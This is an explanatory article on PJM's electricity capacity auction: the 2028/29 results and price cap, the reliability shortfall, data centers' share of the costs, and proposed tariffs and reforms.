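PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand for a "delivery year", which runs from June through May. It uses this forecast to calculate a reliability requirement, the amount of capacity that should limit shortages to one event in ten years. Power plants and customers who agree to cut their use on request then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, subject to limits on how much power it can move between areas, and normally pays all accepted suppliers in an area the same price. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for the capacity.

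PJM's auction measures capacity as "unforced capacity", which is a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably that type of plant is likely to perform when the grid is under most strain. A 100-megawatt solar farm therefore counts for much less than a 100-megawatt nuclear reactor.

The latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year from June 2028. PJM (2026) reports that it bought 138,318 megawatts and that utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 10,864. The total of 149,182 megawatts was 6,831 megawatts, or about 4%, short of the requirement. The previous auction, the first to leave the whole of PJM below its requirement, fell short by about 6,500 megawatts.

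The price was $325 per megawatt-day, the maximum federal regulators allowed. The table is based on PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds the forecast peak.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Reserve margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
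| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

PJM's customers use roughly 800 billion kWh a year, so $16.4 billion works out to about 2 cents per kWh, compared with 0.3 cents in 2024/25. Actual costs differ because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

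Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of PJM and $776.69 around Chicago, according to a simulation in the same document. The total cost would have risen by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion, and PJM would have gained only 77 megawatts, since it had already accepted 99% of the capacity on offer. For 2028/29, the cap therefore saved customers billions of dollars and barely reduced reliability. Its longer-term effect is less clear because, as PJM acknowledges, low prices can discourage investment in new plants.

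High prices have brought few new plants so far. New plants and upgrades of existing ones contributed only 525 megawatts to the July auction. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) explains that investors are wary because nobody knows how many data centers will open and because PJM may soon change the market's rules. A gas plant has to earn money for decades, while the auction guarantees a price for only one year.

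### What the shortfall means for reliability

PJM would still have 14.7% more capacity than its forecast peak, so the shortfall against the requirement doesn't mean there will be blackouts in 2028. PJM describes the consequence as slimmer reserves and greater risk. If a severe heat wave or cold spell coincided with breakdowns at several large plants, operators would have fewer plants to call on and would be more likely to ask customers to cut their use or, as a last resort, impose rolling blackouts.

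The size of the shortfall is also uncertain because it depends on a forecast of demand two years ahead. The forecast peak was 1,375 megawatts higher than in the previous auction, largely because of new data centers and other large users, but the capacity requirement rose by 3,613 megawatts. Most of the gap between those two increases came from a change in the factor that converts peak demand into required capacity. PJM also gave many gas plants more credit than the year before, so part of the increase in both supply and the requirement came from changes in how PJM counts capacity.

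Forecasts of the shortfall have changed a lot. After PJM lowered its load forecast in January 2026, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the gap to narrow by 3 to 4 GW in the next two auctions, Utility Dive reported. The gap widened slightly in July, and then the region's utilities cut their own forecasts for large customers. In *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reports that the Jefferies analysts estimate PJM might now need to buy as little as 630 MW to fill the gap, less than a tenth of the original figure.

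That purchase, known as the reliability backstop, is a one-time attempt to secure the missing capacity. PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). On October 29, PJM (2026) filed an amended version that would start on March 1, 2027, recalculate the shortfall, and charge the cost to the large users responsible for it.

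PJM (2026) forecasts that it will have enough power this coming winter under expected conditions. It has 182,426 megawatts of operational capacity. It forecasts that demand will peak at about 147,500 megawatts, which would be a winter record, and that exports will take about 3,200 more. That leaves almost 32,000 megawatts for breakdowns and unexpectedly cold weather.

NERC warned in its January 2026 assessment that demand was growing faster than new resources in much of the country. It has also warned that many data centers might disconnect from the grid at once. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia briefly disturbed the voltage, and data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power within seconds. The grid suddenly had more power than it needed, and operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. Data centers would need equipment and settings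 that keep them connected through brief disturbances to prevent such an event, which more power plants would not do.

*PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC set deadlines in July for reliability standards that deal with data centers. Until now, most reliability standards have applied to the companies that generate and transmit power, not to customers such as data centers.

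### How much of PJM's capacity cost comes from data centers

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the July capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of $63.6 billion to them, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The monitor calculates such figures by comparing the actual auction with a hypothetical one that leaves out existing and forecast data centers.

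Data centers don't pay most of this cost themselves, because when supply is tight, a small increase in demand raises the price of every megawatt. In an invented example, PJM needs 130,000 megawatts at $150 per megawatt-day without data centers, and 138,000 at $325 with them. The annual cost rises from $7.1 billion to $16.4 billion. The data centers pay a little under $1 billion for their 8,000 megawatts, and everyone else pays $8.3 billion more for the same capacity.

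Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, they rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on AI infrastructure to investors and companies, so its clients have an interest in the answer. But the auction results give some support to the idea that PJM's rules matter. PJM changed how it credits plants for the 2025/26 auction, in which the price jumped from $28.92 to $269.92, and it says the change accounts for part of the drop in capacity on offer since then.

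Both estimates could be right. Each is an estimate of how much cheaper the auctions would have been without one cause, and when the market is barely short of supply, removing any one of several causes would lower the price. The estimates can therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the cost twice. The monitor's figure also treats all data centers as extra demand, including those that have been customers for years. Removing only the new ones would give a smaller figure.

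The monitor's claim is strongest on the forecast, because customers pay for capacity to serve data centers that may never open, and PJM can't refund the money later. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its next auction, due in December, until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

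### When growth lowers other customers' rates

Much of a utility's cost, such as the cost of its lines and substations, stays the same however much electricity it sells, so higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Berkeley Lab and the consulting firm Brattle compared state electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less, or fall after inflation, in states where demand grew faster.

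Growth in electricity use lowers rates if new customers cost less per kWh to serve than existing ones, and raises them if they cost more. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sales of 10 billion kWh would need to charge an average of 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. If a new data center buys another 2 billion kWh and serving it adds $100 million a year in new lines and equipment, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If serving it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents. At $200 million, the average stays at 10 cents.

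In the years that Berkeley Lab and Brattle studied, many utilities had spare capacity after more than a decade of flat demand, so new customers were cheap to serve. The EIA's March scenario gives a similar result for energy prices outside Texas, where idle plants can supply most of the extra demand. PJM now lacks spare capacity. When its auction price rises, customers also pay more for old plants as well as new ones, whereas a regulated utility that owns its plants charges customers what those plants actually cost. A new data center is therefore more likely to lower rates in a state with such a utility and surplus plants than in Pennsylvania or New Jersey.

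Even a lower average doesn't guarantee lower household bills. Regulators divide a utility's costs among customer classes, and a data center that negotiates a discount could keep most of the benefit. Transmission is particularly contentious because PJM may spread the cost of a new line over many utilities, including some with few data centers. In *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, Howland (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states criticized a FERC order on large users for leaving open how to divide these costs.

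A utility may build a substation and lines two years before a data center reaches full power, and other customers pay part of the cost in the meantime. If the data center never opens, they may keep paying for decades.

### Special rates for large customers

Many utilities now manage that risk with separate tariffs for very large customers. These typically require a long contract, a deposit, an early exit fee and a minimum monthly payment. Under Ohio's 85% rule, for example, a company that reserved 1,000 MW but used only 300 MW could still have to pay for 850 MW.

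The clearest evidence of an effect comes from AEP Ohio, the utility behind that tariff, which reported that data center requests in its territory dropped from about 30 GW to 13 GW after developers had to make a financial commitment. The utility can now plan for a smaller, more realistic load and build fewer lines that might go unused. The recent cuts to large-load forecasts in PJM could have a similar cause, since the backstop plan would charge large users for new capacity, but delays and cancellations could also explain them.

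There is much less evidence that these tariffs have lowered anyone's bill. Most are too new to show an effect, and they mainly cover a utility's own lines and equipment. They can't stop a data center from raising the capacity price for everyone in PJM, because the auction sets a single price. On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules.

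Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. PJM would hold separate auctions for those that can't, with 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay a price based only on their own demand, and investors would get the long-term revenue that the ordinary auction doesn't offer. Data centers would pay more, and some might have to wait until new plants were ready.

Federal and state officials called for a backstop purchase with 15-year terms and wanted utilities with data centers to pay first, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. They also asked PJM to keep the price cap for two more auctions, including the one due in December. In November, grid operators sent FERC proposals for connecting large users. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large users in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules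 for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Flexible demand could help with both cost and reliability. PJM's "Connect and Manage" plan would let data centers connect before enough capacity exists to serve them at all times, if they agree to cut their use when the grid is short. If data centers could reliably cut 6,831 megawatts of demand during the worst hours of the year, they would cover roughly all of the July shortfall without any new power plants. Operators of AI data centers may be reluctant because idle chips are expensive, but many already have batteries or generators that could power their facilities for a few hours.

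Some utilities are negotiating individual deals instead. Kentucky Power has applied to serve a data center campus planned by TeraWulf, which could need 1 GW by 2029. TeraWulf would cover the estimated financing costs of the new infrastructure and pay for $100 million in winter bill credits for households, according to a December report by EconoTimes (2026). State regulators have not yet approved the plan.
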